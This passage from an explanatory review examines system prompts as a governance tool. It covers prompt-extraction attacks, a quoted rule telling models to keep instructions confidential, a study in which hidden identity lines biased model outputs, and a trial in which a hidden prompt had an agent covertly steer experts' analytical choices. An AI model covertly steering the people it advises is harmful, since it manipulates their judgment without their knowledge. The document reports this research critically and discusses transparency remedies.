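| Security | Defensive instructions block some attacks | Attackers can extract prompts or use them to cause harm |
| Implementation | Software can write effective prompts | Such prompts may drift from their intended meaning |
| Auditability | Records let auditors trace decisions | Results from one model may not apply to another |

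The last two goals concern how people write and inspect the instructions, while the others concern the system's behaviour.

Neumann and colleagues argue that regulators who rely on prompts assume that a reader can tell from the text what its author intended, and that the text predicts how the model will behave. They conclude that neither assumption holds reliably, so disclosure can create a "false sense of control". A company could write an exemplary prompt for the regulator to read, yet run a system that often doesn't follow it.

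An inspector who read Northmoor's line 6 would learn that the company doesn't want improper refund promises. Only tests of the whole assistant, with its documents and checks in place, would show whether it makes five of them in 10,000 answers or 500.

The review collects claims without combining the measurements behind them, so it can't show how often prompts fail. Many of the claims that contradict each other could also each be true of different models or tasks. The researchers say that better models alone won't solve the problem. That seems too strong for the developer's own layer, since its text predicts behaviour better as models become more obedient. But it is true for text that the inspector never receives and for prompts that change after the inspection.

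They therefore recommend that companies publish test results alongside prompts, record each change and the reason for it, test how the layers interact, and set pass marks before release. They advise regulators not to prescribe particular wording unless it works across different models.

### A line about the user

A base prompt can also change answers in ways its author didn't intend. To test this, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, told six closed models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as union leaders or Buddhists. They put this information in either the base prompt or the user's message. Each model then described all 50 groups, and software scored how negative each description was.

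Their measure of bias is the range of scores that one group receives across audiences. If centrists score 0.7 when the user is a socialist, 0.2 when the user is a liberal, and something in between for everyone else, the range is 0.5. The table shows how much larger the average range was with the information in the base prompt:

| Provider | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
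| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

When the base prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the user gave the same information, the model described centrists neutrally.

The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios. In one about organ transplants, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the user was described as Black in the base prompt, and A, B, C, D when the same description was in the user's message. The two rankings differ in the order of one of the six pairs of patients, which gives a rank correlation of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. For five of the six models, rankings differed more from those for an unidentified user when the information was in the base prompt than when it was in the user's message.

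But the prompts differed in wording as well as position. The base prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message just said "I am" and named the group. The extra instruction is practically a request for a slanted answer, so it could explain much of the effect. The study is better evidence that a hidden line about the user can distort an answer than that the line's position caused the distortion.

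Northmoor's software might add "The passenger is a pensioner" so that the assistant quotes the right fare. Ablating that line would show whether it has side effects.

### An agent with a hidden preference

Users may not notice what a model's base prompt steers them toward. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, analysing an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and deciding whether to expand or end it.

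The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four choices, each with two defensible options. The analyst had to decide whether to measure success by crop per hectare or by crop per dollar spent, which method of comparison to use, which farms to include and how to weight them. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt told it to argue for that option. The final recommendation also had a randomly assigned lean.

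KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions forbade it to falsify data and told it to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, where chance would give 50%. On the final recommendation, the lean had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

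When the specialists explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking people is therefore a poor way to measure how much a prompt influenced them.

Both options were reasonable, so the trial doesn't show that experts would accept a bad one. The cooperative was fictional, and the specialists may have put less effort into choices that didn't matter to them. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. No participant knew about the lean, so the trial can't show whether disclosing it would have weakened its effect.

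Similarly, Northmoor could instruct its assistant to favour a weekly bus pass whenever it costs about the same as day tickets. Each answer could be truthful, but a passenger who saw only one conversation would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

Turner suggests using standing instructions in the opposite way, to make an agent point out each choice and explain why the analyst might decide differently. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, proposes that companies put their stated values into the prompts of all their agents, and that citizens might vote on parts of a government's prompt. Lasser also warns that this could make decisions dangerously uniform, and that a company could train a preference into the model, where publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

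### Publishing the prompt or keeping it secret

The strongest argument for publishing base prompts is that the people affected can find problems the company missed or put there on purpose. Grok's users did so in February 2025. A passenger who could read the instruction about weekly passes would know to compare prices. Users can't rely on asking the assistant for its instructions, because developers often tell models to keep them confidential. The 2025 placement study quotes a prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggested to developers, which instructs the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

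A published prompt may still be incomplete or out of date, as Grok's was in July. Anthropic's published prompts also leave out most of the tool instructions that appear in leaked versions. Even a complete prompt doesn't show how the model behaves. These are good reasons to publish test results and a dated record of changes as well, but the text is still useful. Readers learn something important about a company's intentions from an instruction to favour one product, even if the model follows it only half the time.

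Companies that keep prompts secret want to stop competitors from copying their work and attackers from finding gaps in the wording. A prompt can also contain details of the company's systems. If Northmoor's base prompt explained that staff review a passenger's third refund claim in a month, a dishonest passenger who read it would make only two claims a month to avoid review.

But many base prompts leak, as the collection of 407 showed, and attempts to extract prompts had high success rates in several of the studies in the 2026 review. Northmoor can move the rule about third claims into its payment software. If the model never receives the rule, no passenger can talk the assistant into revealing it. Secrecy may still delay a competitor who wants to copy the rest of the prompt.

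There are options between full publication and full secrecy. Under the EU's code, evaluators get the prompt, but publication isn't required. Northmoor could publish its seven lines with the date of each change, and give an auditor the complete requests, including the documents and any text its software adds about the passenger. Only the provider can disclose the messages that the provider inserts.
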